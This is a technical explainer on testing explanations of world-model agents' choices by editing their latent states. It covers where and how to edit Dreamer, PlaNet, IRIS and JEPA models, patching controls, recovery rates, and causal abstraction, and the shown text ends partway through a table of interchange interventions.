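# Causal interventions on the latent states of world models to explain agent choices

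## World-model agents and what it means to edit their latent state

A world model is a learned model that predicts how an environment will change, usually given an agent's actions. Some AI agents have one. For example, the agent might be a robot arm with a camera or a program that plays a video game. In these agents, the world model compresses incoming images into a much smaller internal summary, called the latent state, and the agent's next action depends on that summary.

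The latent state lies between an agent's observations and its actions, so it is a natural place to test explanations of the agent's behaviour. Suppose an agent in a maze game steps left, and the proposed explanation is that an enemy stood on the right. A researcher can test this with a latent edit, which means changing the enemy's position in the latent state, leaving the screen unchanged, and letting the rest of the computation run. If the explanation is right, the agent should no longer step left. How strongly the result supports the explanation depends on what the latent state contains and how the agent computes its action from it, and agents differ a lot in both.

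*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), from a team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, traces the idea of a world model to Kenneth Craik's 1943 proposal that organisms hold "working models" of the physical world in their minds. It finds no consensus among AI researchers on what a world model is or what it should predict. Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, distinguishes explicit world models, which contain a dynamics function that can be run forward, from implicit ones, in which predictive regularities are spread through a large network with no separate dynamics function. The agents described below (PlaNet, Dreamer, IRIS and the JEPA planners) all have explicit world models.

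### The recurrent state-space model

A single frame rarely shows everything that matters. It does not show how fast a ball is moving or what is behind a wall, so a latent state has to accumulate evidence over time. Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*, introduced a design for this, the recurrent state-space model (RSSM), as the world model of their agent PlaNet. Their later Dreamer agents took it over. The third Dreamer, which Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, tested on more than 150 tasks, has these components:

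$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{memory:}\quad & h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}) \\
\text{posterior code:}\quad & z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t) \\
\text{prior code:}\quad & \hat z_t \sim p(\hat z_t \mid h_t) \\
\text{reward:}\quad & \hat r_t \sim p(\hat r_t \mid h_t, z_t) \\
\text{continuation:}\quad & \hat c_t \sim p(\hat c_t \mid h_t, z_t) \\
\text{image:}\quad & \hat x_t \sim p(\hat x_t \mid h_t, z_t)
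\end{aligned}
$$

Here $x_t$ is the observation at step $t$, $a_t$ is the action, and $\sim$ means that the model samples from a distribution. A recurrent network computes the memory $h_t$ deterministically from the previous memory, code and action. An encoder combines $h_t$ with the current image to produce the posterior code $z_t$. A second network predicts the same code from $h_t$ alone, before the image arrives, and that prediction is the prior code $\hat z_t$. The latent state is the pair $(h_t, z_t)$.

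Training brings the prior and the posterior closer by penalising the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. Once the two are close, the model can run without images. It uses $\hat z_t$ in place of $z_t$, takes an action, updates the memory, draws the next code, and repeats. The resulting sequence of latent states is called an imagined rollout.

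The PlaNet paper argues that the state needs both parts because a purely deterministic state cannot represent several possible futures, and a planner easily exploits its errors, while a purely random state has trouble retaining information over many steps. In the experiments, planning worked well only with both. The split complicates editing because the same fact may be stored in both parts. If an edit moves the enemy to the left in $z$ while $h$ still carries several steps of evidence that it is on the right, the edited state is inconsistent.

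The last three equations describe heads, networks that each compute one quantity from the latent state: the expected reward, whether the episode continues, and a reconstruction of the image. Dreamer adds an actor, which maps the latent state to an action, and a critic, which estimates value, the discounted sum of future rewards $R_t = \sum_{\tau \ge 0} \gamma^\tau r_{t+\tau}$ with $\gamma = 0.997$.

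People find the image head (the decoder) the most useful because it turns a latent state back into a picture, but PlaNet's planner and Dreamer's actor don't use it to choose actions. If the decoder produces a convincing picture of the edited maze with the enemy now on the left, that shows only that the decoder responds to the edit. The actor is a different network with its own weights, and it may respond to something else in the state.

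### Token models and joint-embedding models

Two other families of world model have latent states of a different kind. *Transformers are Sample-Efficient World Models* (Micheli, Alonso and Fleuret, 2022) introduced IRIS, an agent for Atari games. Its autoencoder turns each 64 × 64-pixel frame into 16 tokens from a vocabulary of 512. A transformer, the type of network behind language models, then predicts the next frame's tokens one at a time from earlier tokens and actions. It also predicts the reward and whether the episode ends. The survey *World Models* (2026) calls IRIS a pivotal advance and lists successors such as DART, which adds explicit memory tokens.

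The latent state of a token model is a short string of symbols. An edit replaces some of these symbols with others, so it can change only what the symbols encode. In the game *Alien*, Micheli and his coauthors found that frames reconstructed from 16 tokens often omitted the player, and that using 64 tokens restored the player. When the player was missing from the 16-token code, no edit to that code could have changed the player's position.

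A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) does not learn by reconstructing its observations. An encoder turns observations into vectors, or embeddings, and a predictor learns to compute the next embedding from the current one and the action. *What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?* (Terver, Yang and colleagues, 2025) defines JEPA world models as those whose predictor learns only from its error in predicting embeddings, with no heads for reconstruction, reward, value or policy. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained such a model, V-JEPA 2-AC, on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm. It represents a frame as a 16 × 16 grid of vectors with 1,408 numbers each, or about 360,000 numbers in total. Because the model has no decoder to render an edited state as an image, a researcher has to train a separate decoder or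 find some other way to read the state.

### Two routes from latent state to action

PlaNet has no actor. Before each action, it runs a decision-time planner, a procedure that chooses an action by comparing imagined rollouts. The planner draws a batch of candidate action sequences from a Gaussian distribution and runs the world model forward once for each. It adds up the predicted rewards for each sequence, refits the Gaussian to the highest-scoring sequences, and repeats. After a set number of rounds, it returns the Gaussian's mean action for the current step. When the next observation arrives, it starts over.

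V-JEPA 2-AC works in a similar way, except that it has no reward to add up. The user supplies a picture of the goal, and the planner looks for the actions $\hat a_{1:T}$ that minimise

$$
\mathcal{E}(\hat a_{1:T}) = \lVert P(\hat a_{1:T};\, s_k, z_k) - z_g \rVert_1 ,
$$

the distance between the embedding $P$ that the model predicts after $T$ steps and the embedding $z_g$ of the goal. Here $z_k$ is the embedding of the current frame and $s_k$ is the arm's current pose. The robot carries out the first action, and the planner solves the problem again from the new frame.

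Dreamer also relies on imagined rollouts, but only during training. The world model generates rollouts (16 steps long in the third version), the critic scores them, and the actor learns to produce actions that lead to high scores. In the actual environment, the agent samples its action from the actor "without lookahead", as Hafner and colleagues put it. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls Dreamer's method background planning, in contrast to PlaNet's planning at every step. The newer Dreamer 4 still learns its behaviour by reinforcement learning inside its world model. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap used it to obtain diamonds in Minecraft from recorded data alone.

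This difference determines which explanations make sense. "It went left because it predicted a collision on the right" can be literally true of PlaNet, because the planner can reject a rollout that goes right and scores badly. Overwriting that predicted outcome can change the ranking of the candidates and therefore the action. Dreamer runs no such rollout when it acts, so changing the reward head's output at that moment does not affect the action. A researcher could alter the predictions and retrain the actor on them, but this would produce a different agent, whose behaviour would be better evidence of how training shaped the original agent than of why the original turned left.

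The policy in IRIS takes reconstructed frames as input, both in training and in play, so the decoder is on the path to the action but the transformer is not. Editing the current tokens can change the agent's current action because it changes the frame that the policy receives, whereas editing the transformer's prediction of the next frame cannot.

| Changed at run time | Dreamer | PlaNet | IRIS | V-JEPA 2-AC |
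|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current latent state | can change the action | can change the action | can change the action, through the decoded frame | can change the action |
| Imagined future state | no effect | can change the action | no effect | can change the action |
| Predicted reward | no effect | can change the action | no effect | no reward head |
| Decoded current image | no effect | no effect | can change the action | no decoder |

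Predictions can still influence a Dreamer-style actor if something feeds them back into the current state. Benfeghoul, Guo and colleagues (2024) did this with DreamerV3 in *When in Doubt, Think Slow*. At each step they ran short rollouts from the current state, measured how uncertain the imagined futures were, and adjusted $h_t$ by gradient steps to reduce that uncertainty. They then recomputed $z_t$ from the adjusted $h_t$ and the same image, and let the actor choose. This improved performance on visual 3D navigation tasks. They wanted to improve the agent, not to test explanations, but in their experiment the rollouts affected the action only by changing $(h_t, z_t)$.

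*Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) gives another reason for caution about the rollouts of agents that learn from reward. It measures how closely rollouts match the latent states that the encoder later infers from real observations. On three simple control tasks, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 (a planner that also has learned value and policy networks) could earn high reward even when their rollouts were inaccurate after only a few steps. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider then removed TD-MPC2's reward, value and policy heads and planned on its dynamics alone. For the versions trained on images, reward fell sharply on two of the three tasks, so the removed heads had evidently been compensating for poor predictions. A JEPA planner has no such heads, and the one they tested did badly where its rollouts were poor. Even when an agent plans, then, a researcher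 cannot assume that the imagined future drives its choice.

### Setting a variable and reading one

The term "intervention" comes from Judea Pearl's theory of causation. Pearl's hierarchy, as Oh summarises it, has three levels. The first is seeing, written $P(y \mid x)$, which is the probability of $y$ given that one has observed $x$. The second is doing, written $P(y \mid do(x))$, which is the probability of $y$ if one sets $x$. The do-operator cuts $x$ off from its usual causes and fixes its value. The third level is imagining, which concerns what would have happened in a case that has already taken place.

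Recorded behavior and interventions can support different explanations of the maze agent's choices. Suppose enemies on the right mostly turn up in corridors with the exit on the left. An agent that heads for exits and ignores enemies will then step left in most of the recorded moments with an enemy on the right, so $P(\text{left} \mid \text{enemy right})$ will be high. But if we move only the enemy in one of those moments, the agent still steps left, so the enemy doesn't explain the step.

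Intervening on a neural network is convenient because a researcher can overwrite any number in it and run the computation again. In medicine or economics, setting a variable is usually expensive and sometimes impossible. The difficulty with networks is knowing which numbers represent the enemy and changing them without disturbing the rest. Claims at Pearl's third level, about what the agent would have done at a particular moment, also require holding fixed the hidden noise of that moment, including the random draw of $z_t$.

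Editing a latent state intervenes on the model, so it shows how the agent's own computation responds to the change, and the world might respond differently. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) notes that a predictor trained by passive observation can learn that two events tend to occur together without identifying what would happen if someone changed one of them. *Do-JEPA* (2026) tries to correct this during training. It runs the simulator twice from the same saved state, once under the chosen action and once under a reference action, and trains the model on the difference between the two latent futures. On one model that learned from images, this lowered the error in predicted effects by 28.4% compared with a control trained on the same data. Such training makes a world model more accurate, but explaining an agent's choice does not require an accurate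 model. If a model has wrongly learned that red doors cause explosions, and the agent avoids a red door for that reason, the correct explanation of its choice includes that mistake.

To find where a latent state holds a quantity, researchers usually begin by training a probe, a small model that predicts the quantity from the state. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) gives the formal setup for language models, which applies directly to world models. Researchers run the trained model on many inputs, record its internal states, label each state with the true value of the quantity, and train a separate classifier $g$ to predict the label from the state. For the maze agent, $g(h_t, z_t)$ would output the enemy's position. High accuracy on new examples indicates that the state carries information about the enemy.

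Even that modest conclusion needs controls, several of which Belinkov reviews. Probes often score surprisingly well on networks with random weights, so raw accuracy means little without a baseline. Hewitt and Liang trained probes on randomised labels, which a probe can match only by memorising them, and found that nonlinear probes in particular could do so. A low score is also ambiguous, because the probe may be too simple to extract information that is present.

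### Four claims of rising strength

Reports about latent states make claims that differ a good deal in strength. For the maze agent they would be these:

1. A probe can read the enemy's position from the latent state.
2. Editing the position in the latent state changes what the world model predicts.
3. Editing the position changes the agent's action.
4. The enemy's position explains the action.

The first claim is about correlation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, notes that a representation can hold information that later computation never uses, such as leftovers from an earlier stage of processing. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the general problem as relying on information when evidence of use is needed.

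World-model agents are especially prone to this gap because of how they learn. In DreamerV2 (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models*, 2020), the latent state has to support reconstructing whole images, and the world model stays fixed while the actor learns, so the actor's training cannot remove information the actor does not need. One should therefore expect the state to contain the colour of the walls, the score display and much else that has no bearing on where the agent goes next, all of which a probe will find. In related work on language models, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained models on data where a certain property was useless for the task, and probes could still learn to predict that property.

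Decoding does not establish the second claim either. In one of their simulations, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider left the encoding of the state intact and added noise to the transitions that the planner used. Probes still recovered the state perfectly ($R^2 = 1$), but the rollouts and the reward got worse. A state can therefore encode the right information even when the dynamics function handles it incorrectly. Supporting the second claim requires making the edit and observing what follows. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) sets a fairly demanding standard for this test. The edit must start the intended sequence of later states, not just change an immediate readout, and the result must differ from what happens with no edit, a random edit or an edit aimed at the wrong target.

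Whether the second claim supports the third depends on how the agent chooses its action. A planner such as PlaNet uses its predictions to choose, so evidence about the predictions is some evidence about the choice. In Dreamer, the dynamics function and the actor are separate networks that take the same input. An edit might change every later imagined frame without changing the action, or change the action while barely changing the rollout. Only measuring the action can show whether the edit affected it.

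A changed action is still not an explanation, because a large enough random disturbance will change what almost any agent does. For the fourth claim, the action has to change as the explanation predicts across many situations, and the edit must leave other things, such as the exit, where they were. Researchers can test this systematically with interchange interventions, which copy the enemy's position from another run of the same model and check whether the agent then acts as predicted. Suppose the maze agent steps right when the edit puts the enemy on the left, stays put when the edit removes the enemy, and doesn't change its action when the same procedure moves a harmless object. That would be decent evidence that it was avoiding the enemy. A probe that locates the enemy with 99% accuracy would not provide this evidence, because it could be just as accurate if the agent never used the enemy's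 position.

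## How an edit to a recurrent latent state is made and measured

To move the enemy in the maze agent's latent state, a researcher must decide where in the network to write the new value, where to get that value, how long to keep it in place, what to measure afterwards, and what to compare the measurement with. Any of these choices can change the result. An agent that relies on the enemy's position may seem to ignore it because the edit went into the wrong half of the state or wore off before it could affect a decision.

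### Where to make the edit

Researchers can edit a recurrent state-space model at four main sites: the posterior code $z_t$, the memory $h_t$, a state inside an imagined rollout, and the output of a reward or value head.

An edit to $z_t$ can change Dreamer's current action, but the encoder computes a new code at the next step, so the edit persists only in what the recurrent network carried over into $h_{t+1}$.

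Edits to $h_t$ tend to last longer, but their effect depends on timing within the step, because the encoder takes $h_t$ as an input. If the researcher changes $h_t$ before the encoder runs, the new code will partly reflect the change, but if the change comes afterwards, the code will still reflect the old memory and the actor will receive a memory and a code that may be inconsistent. Readers can't tell when the edit was made if a write-up says only "we edited the memory".

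Edits to imagined states affect an agent's choice only if the agent plans when it acts, as PlaNet does. Hafner and colleagues report that PlaNet's planner evaluates thousands of action sequences at every step, so overwriting one state in one rollout changes only one candidate. Testing the explanation "it went left because it predicted a collision on the right" therefore requires a rule, such as replacing the collision with a clear corridor in every rollout that goes right. Edits to the reward head must also depend on what happens in the rollout, because adding an equal bonus to every rollout leaves their ranking unchanged.

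Editing a reward or value head can also change a Dreamer agent's action if the agent has an added decision-time planner, as in *Dream-MPC* (2026). The planner scores imagined trajectories with the reward and value models and improves its candidate actions by following gradients. Replacing a predicted reward with a constant changes the score and also removes that reward's influence on the action updates, because a constant has a gradient of zero.

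### Where the new value comes from

One way to obtain a state is through the model's own encoder. The researcher alters the observations, runs the model on the altered sequence and takes the resulting state. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* obtains its reference states this way. Its world model has a recurrent state of 192 numbers and predicts the motion of two colliding discs. The experimenters changed one velocity component of one disc at a chosen moment, passed the altered observation through the model's usual update, and checked that the model could predict the new future. For the maze agent, the researcher would have to alter earlier frames as well as the last, because $h_t$ accumulates evidence over many steps.

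Using the whole re-encoded state amounts to showing the agent a different scene. For a narrower edit, the experimenters took the differences between altered and original states over many training pairs and extracted a few directions that captured them. They then fitted a map that predicts, from the original physical state and the requested velocity change, how far to move along each direction. The resulting edit is

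$$
\delta = U c, \qquad U \in \mathbb{R}^{192 \times 4},\; c \in \mathbb{R}^4 ,
$$

where the columns of $U$ are the directions and $c$ holds the four distances. Once the map exists, a new edit requires no altered observation.

A second source is a donor run, a method interpretability researchers usually call activation patching. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) emphasises that the direction of copying matters. Suppose the agent steps left in run A, where there is an enemy on the right, and goes straight on in run B, where there is no enemy. Copying part of A's state into B tests whether that part is sufficient to produce the step left. Copying the same part of B's state into A tests whether A's original value was necessary for the step.

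The two tests can give different results. Suppose $h$ and $z$ both record the enemy, and the agent steps left when either one does. Copying only B's $z$ or only B's $h$ into A then changes nothing, because the other half still records the enemy, but copying either half of A into B produces the step. If instead the agent steps left only when both halves record the enemy, the results reverse, because each half is necessary but not sufficient. Heimersheim and Nanda describe these two cases as OR and AND gates. Since a recurrent state-space model can easily store the same fact in both halves, a researcher who copies in only one direction risks missing a real effect.

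Copying from a donor run also copies whatever else differed between the two runs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, warns that a copied value may be incompatible with the context that receives it. *A weekend trying to teleport objects in Yann LeCun's world model*, a blog post by orikabeli, describes a related problem in a small JEPA model of a simulated arm pushing a T-shaped block. Copying activations from a frame with the arm further left also changed the block's angle, which made the method seem not to work. When the donor and recipient frames had the same block angle, the edit moved the arm's position about 5.5 times as much as the other measured quantities.

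Adding a direction to the state needs no donor. The edit is $s' = s + \alpha w$, where $s$ is the state, $\alpha$ scales the edit, and $w$ is either the weight vector of a linear probe or the average of states with some property minus the average of states without it. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses probe vectors on an agent that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. That agent has no explicit world model, but its recurrent state keeps a separate vector of 32 numbers for each square of the board, so the experimenters could add $w$ at one square without editing the others. An RSSM has no such layout, and a direction for the enemy's position may overlap with directions for other things. The best choice of $w$ is also hard to predict. orikabeli found that probe directions moved the arm more selectively than differences of means, but noted that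 studies of language models had reported differences of means doing as well or better.

Dreamer's discrete codes make this method awkward. In DreamerV2, Hafner and colleagues replaced PlaNet's Gaussian code with 32 categorical variables of 32 classes each, so $z$ is a list of 1,024 zeros and ones, with exactly one 1 in each group of 32. Adding a vector to that list generally produces fractions, or several nonzero entries in one group, and no observation could have produced such a code. A researcher can instead swap whole classes, or add the vector to the encoder's scores for the classes and then sample a code as usual. The memory $h$ doesn't have this problem because it is continuous in every version.

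Even if a code is valid, the model may almost never produce it. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, mix 1% of a uniform distribution into DreamerV3's code probabilities. For a variable with 32 classes, this gives every class a probability of at least 0.03%. Every combination of classes is therefore possible, but this is only weak evidence that the actor responds sensibly to all of them.

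Another source is a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden vector as a much longer list of features, only a few of them active, and then reconstructs the vector from the list. The researcher clamps one feature to a chosen value and converts the list back. In the usual notation, $h$ is any hidden vector and $z$ is its list of features, so these are not the $h$ and $z$ of Dreamer. The edit is

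$$
h' = h + \mathrm{Dec}(z') - \mathrm{Dec}(z),
$$

where $\mathrm{Dec}$ is the decoder and $z'$ is the list after clamping. Using $\mathrm{Dec}(z')$ on its own would discard everything that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, whereas adding only the difference keeps that residual. With a linear decoder, clamping feature $i$ from $z_i$ to $v$ simply adds $(v - z_i)\,d_i$, where $d_i$ is the feature's decoder vector.

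In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) show how much the residual can matter. They replaced hidden states in the robot policy OpenVLA with the autoencoder's full reconstructions and changed nothing else. At one middle layer, the reconstruction explained 99.9% of the variance, yet the robot's success rate fell from 68% to zero. Another policy, $\pi_{0.5}$, kept a success rate above 95% under the same treatment. Even when the residual is preserved, a feature may not represent what its label suggests. Among the five features that best predicted the block's vertical position in orikabeli's model, only two tracked that position more closely than anything else.

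Finally, a researcher can search for a state that gives the desired prediction:

$$
s' = \arg\min_{\tilde s}\; \bigl(g(\tilde s) - y\bigr)^2 + \lambda \lVert \tilde s - s \rVert^2 .
$$

Here $g$ is a prediction such as the expected reward, $y$ is the value wanted, and $\lambda$ penalises large changes. Benfeghoul and colleagues used a method of this kind when they took gradient steps on $h_t$ to reduce uncertainty. The method needs neither labels nor a donor, but the search will follow any quirk of $g$ that reduces the error. It may find a state that makes the reward head output "collision" without containing anything like a collision, so the output of $g$ cannot show that the edit succeeded. A separately trained probe is a better but imperfect check.

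Researchers also overwrite activations with zeros, mostly to test whether a component matters. *reward-lens* (2026), which presents a software library for studying reward models, describes zeroing as out of distribution by construction. A zero activation does not usually represent the absence of something, such as an enemy.

### How long the edit lasts

Suppose an agent's memory contains a single number $m$, the estimated probability that a door is open. The short route goes through the door and is worth $10m$, while the long route is always worth 6. The agent therefore takes the short route whenever $m$ is above 0.6. At each step an observation code $z$ arrives and the memory updates as

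$$
m' = 0.8\,m + 0.2\,z .
$$

The door is open, and $z$ and $m$ are both steady at 0.9. The proposed explanation, which is correct by construction, is that the agent takes the short route because its memory represents the door as open.

A researcher who tests the explanation by setting $z$ to 0 for one step gets $m = 0.72$. The short route is now worth 7.2, so the agent still takes it and the explanation seems to fail. This is a false negative, which occurs because the memory gives any one observation a weight of only 0.2. Setting $m$ itself to 0.2 changes the agent's choice at once, because the short route is then worth 2, but further observations of 0.9 raise $m$ again.

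| Edit | $m$ at five successive steps | Route |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90, 0.90, 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 | short throughout |
| $z = 0$ once | 0.72, 0.76, 0.78, 0.81, 0.83 | short throughout |
| $z = 0$ at every step | 0.72, 0.58, 0.46, 0.37, 0.29 | long from the second step |
| $m = 0.2$ once | 0.20, 0.34, 0.45, 0.54, 0.61 | long, then short again |

After four updates, $m$ is 0.61 and the agent returns to its old choice. If the agent reached the fork in the corridor only then, the researcher would again see no effect. Holding $z$ at 0 does change the route, but one step late.

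No observations arrive during an imagined rollout to undo an edit. *Compact but Moving* (2026), a follow-up to the two-disc experiment, follows a single patch through 12 steps of such a rollout and reports that its effect can remain strong while moving out of the latent directions that were patched. An edit that lasts 12 steps in imagination might disappear within a few steps of live play, where the encoder keeps correcting the state.

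When researchers hold an edit in place, they normally fix only the part or direction of interest, because freezing all of $h$ prevents the agent from remembering anything new. How long to hold an edit depends on what it is meant to represent. In the Sokoban experiments, the researchers marked the squares of a short route as ones the agent would never enter, and they repeated that edit at every step. They also added a second vector pointing down the longer route, but stopped once the agent or box had moved in that direction, because the vector was no longer relevant.

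One-off and sustained edits also measure different things, and *Humanoid Locomotion with a Fly-Inspired Recurrent Controller* (2026) uses both. In 21 episodes, the experimenters reset the controller's memory to zero before every decision. Each altered movement affected what the robot encountered next, so this sustained edit measures how the robot behaves without memory, including the knock-on effects. They also made one-off edits at 252 recorded moments, trying six substitutions at each, such as a blank depth image or a zeroed motor state. These substitutions did not alter the recorded run, so they measure how sensitive a single decision is to one input.

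### What to measure

The most direct readout for an explanation of a choice is the actor's output. Dreamer samples its action from a probability distribution, and comparing the distributions before and after the edit is less noisy than comparing two sampled actions. For continuous actions, the humanoid study uses the largest change in any one component of the action:

$$
\Delta = \lVert \pi(\text{edited input}) - \pi(\text{original input}) \rVert_\infty .
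$$

This measures the size of a change but not whether the change matches the explanation's prediction. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports the two separately. Copying a whole 12-token stretch of internal state from a donor changed the agent's preferred action in 25.0% of cases, and changed it to the donor's action in 20.8%. Only the second figure supports an explanation that predicts which action should follow.

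Changes in probability can hide an edit's effect when the probability is already near zero. If the agent has a 1% chance of stepping left, an edit that makes this step far less likely can lower its probability by at most one percentage point. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, recommend comparing logits, the scores from which a network computes its probabilities, partly because probabilities can miss components that work against the right answer.

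The critic's value estimate is simple to record but easy to overinterpret. Like the decoder, the critic is separate from Dreamer's actor, so a drop in estimated value after the enemy moves closer shows only that the critic responds to the enemy. Rollouts have a similar limitation. *World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) describes running DreamerV2's imagination for 50 steps and reading out the predicted actions, rewards, values and images, but the agent did not use those rollouts when it acted. Using the same action sequence in rollouts before and after an edit isolates the edit's effect on the dynamics function's predictions. If the actor chooses new actions instead, the rollouts may differ because of a change in either those predictions or the actor's choices.

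### What to compare it with

The simplest control runs the whole editing procedure but writes back the original value, which should leave the action distribution unchanged. If the distribution changes, the software is at fault or the random draws differed between the two runs. A second control copies the donor's entire latent state, which should reproduce the donor's behaviour. In Dreamer this has to work, because the actor reads only $(h_t, z_t)$, so it tests the editing setup and provides no evidence about the enemy. It is still useful, because a negative result is hard to interpret without an edit that is known to work. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* acknowledges this difficulty, since no steering direction was known to work on the model it tested.

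That paper also shows why every experiment should include a random direction of the same length as a baseline. Adding the direction associated with a target action produced that action in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as adding a random direction. Without the baseline, this might have been mistaken for a weak effect. The random baseline can also be much higher: in one set of Sokoban levels, editing the first layer with random vectors sent the agent down the intended longer route about a third of the time, compared with 94.6% for the probe vectors.

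A random vector controls only for the size of the edit. To test whether the edit is specific, a researcher can change an irrelevant variable by the same method, or measure how much irrelevant variables move when the target does. orikabeli took the second approach, using small, separately trained networks to read the arm's position and the block's position and angle from the edited state. If all the variables shift about equally, the edit is not specific, and the action could have changed for any of several reasons.

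Donor runs allow a neat version of the first approach. *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* tests whether certain channels in a cheese-seeking agent's network record where the cheese is. It overwrites those channels with values from a different random maze. The agent behaved roughly as before when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, even though the walls were different, but its behaviour changed considerably when the cheese was elsewhere. The copying procedure was the same in both cases, so it cannot account for the difference.

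### WorldModelLens and the recovery rate

Most software for editing activations is built for language models that read a sequence of tokens, and doesn't support actions or imagined rollouts. Challagundla, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *One Lens, Many Worlds*, built an open-source library, WorldModelLens, to fill this gap. To use it on a new world model, a researcher writes an adapter with four functions, which encode an observation, advance the state, supply an initial state and sample a code. Decoders, reward heads, actors and critics are optional.

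The library attaches hooks to the model's components. A hook is a function that can record or replace an activation as the model computes it. Each hook has a component name and a time index, so the researcher can change $z$ at step 5 only, or over a range of steps. The library's "intervention replay" reruns a recorded trajectory with the chosen hooks in place and measures how the model's predictions change. This works for studying predictions and the first action that changes. After that action, the researcher needs a live simulator because the recorded observations no longer match what the agent would have observed.

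Challagundla and colleagues provide adapters for Dreamer, PlaNet, IRIS and several other model families, but their only full demonstration is on I-JEPA, an image model with no actions, rewards or actor. The main finding was that the image patches I-JEPA attends to most are often not the ones that most influence its prediction. They describe the library as alpha software and their work on a full-scale Dreamer as in progress. Some adapters re-implement a model without loading its published weights. The library makes it convenient to write edits to a Dreamer agent, but the demonstration doesn't show that such edits can explain the agent's choices.

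To score a patch, the library computes a recovery rate from three runs. The clean run shows the behaviour of interest, the corrupted run has a changed input and lacks that behaviour, and the patched run is the corrupted run with one value copied from the clean run:

$$
\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}} .
$$

A recovery score of 0 means the patch restored nothing, and 1 means it restored the behaviour completely. In the door example, suppose $m$ and $z$ are both 0.9 in the clean run and both 0.2 in the corrupted run. The measurement is the short route's value minus the long route's, which is 3 in the clean run and −4 in the corrupted one. Copying $z$ into the corrupted run before the memory updates gives $m' = 0.34$ and a difference of −2.6, so recovery is 1.4/7, or 0.2. Copying $m$ instead gives $m' = 0.76$, a difference of 1.6, and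 a recovery of 0.8. If the measurement is only whether the agent takes the short route, however, the $z$ patch scores 0 and the $m$ patch scores 1.

The score also depends on how the researcher corrupts the input. In the language model GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda compared adding random noise to a name against replacing the name with a similar one. Noise made the most important layers stand out two to five times as strongly as replacement did, and they suspect this is partly because noise disrupts the network's normal workings. They recommend replacement, which for the maze agent would mean using another ordinary frame with the enemy elsewhere.

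WorldModelLens clamps the recovery rate to the range from 0 to 1, which discards some information. If a patch to the closed-door run lowered $m$ to 0.1, the difference would be −5 and the raw score −0.14, meaning the patch had moved the agent further from the short route. The library would report 0, the same as for a patch that did nothing.

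## Causal abstraction: when an intervention supports an explanation

A recovery rate measures how much of a behaviour one patch restores. An explanation such as "it took the short route because the door was open" has many implications that a single patch doesn't test, including what the agent would do if the door were closed, if the alternative route were different, or if both were changed. Causal abstraction is a theory of how to test these implications as a set.

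We already know all the low-level causes of a neural network's behaviour, because we have its weights and can recompute every activation, but this knowledge explains very little to a person. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) therefore ask in *Causal Abstraction* when a much simpler causal model faithfully describes the same network. Roughly, it does when interventions on the simple model and the matching interventions on the network have matching effects.

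### Matching a network to a simple model

In this theory, a causal model is a set of variables, each with a mechanism, which is a function that computes the variable's value from other variables. In the door example, the short route is worth $10m$, where $m$ is the agent's estimate of the probability that the door is open. Here $m$ is 0.9 when the door is open and 0.2 when it is closed. The long route now takes either four or nine steps. The agent's memory holds this length as a second number, $n$, and the long route is worth $10 - n$, which is 6 or 1. The agent takes whichever route is worth more.

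The proposed simple model leaves out the arithmetic. It has a door variable $D$ (open or closed), a length variable $L$ (4 or 9) and an action:

$$
A = \begin{cases} \text{short route} & \text{if } D = \text{open or } L = 9 \\ \text{long route} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}
$$

The length matters because a nine-step walk is worth less than even a door that is probably closed, which is worth 2.

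Comparing the two requires an alignment map, which here says that $m$ stands for $D$ and $n$ stands for $L$. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, state the condition that the map has to meet. For every input $x$ and every intervention that sets network variables $I$ to values $i$,

$$
\tau\bigl(\mathcal{N}_{I \leftarrow i}(x)\bigr) = \mathcal{H}_{\tau(I \leftarrow i)}\bigl(\tau(x)\bigr),
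$$

where $\mathcal{N}$ is the network, $\mathcal{H}$ is the simple model and $\tau$ translates from the network's terms into the simple model's. On the left, we edit the network, run it and translate the result. On the right, we translate the input and the edit, then run the simple model. The results must agree.

Researchers test this with interchange interventions, which give one variable the value it took in a donor run and let the rest of the computation continue from the run under study. They make the same swap in the simple model, where the answer is known in advance. Using donor values limits the test to values the variable actually takes. If $m$ were 0.05 and the long route had nine steps, the door would be worth only 0.5 and the agent would take the long route, contradicting the simple model. This does not count against the explanation, because $m$ never reaches 0.05.

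Suppose the door is open in the run under study, so the agent takes the short route. Copying the door variable from a donor run must then have the following effects.

| Long route in the run under study | Donor run | Required action | Action if the donor's route length is copied too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 steps | door closed, 4 steps | long route | long route |
| 4 steps | door closed, 9 steps | long route | short route |
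| 9 steps | door closed, 4 steps | short route | long route |
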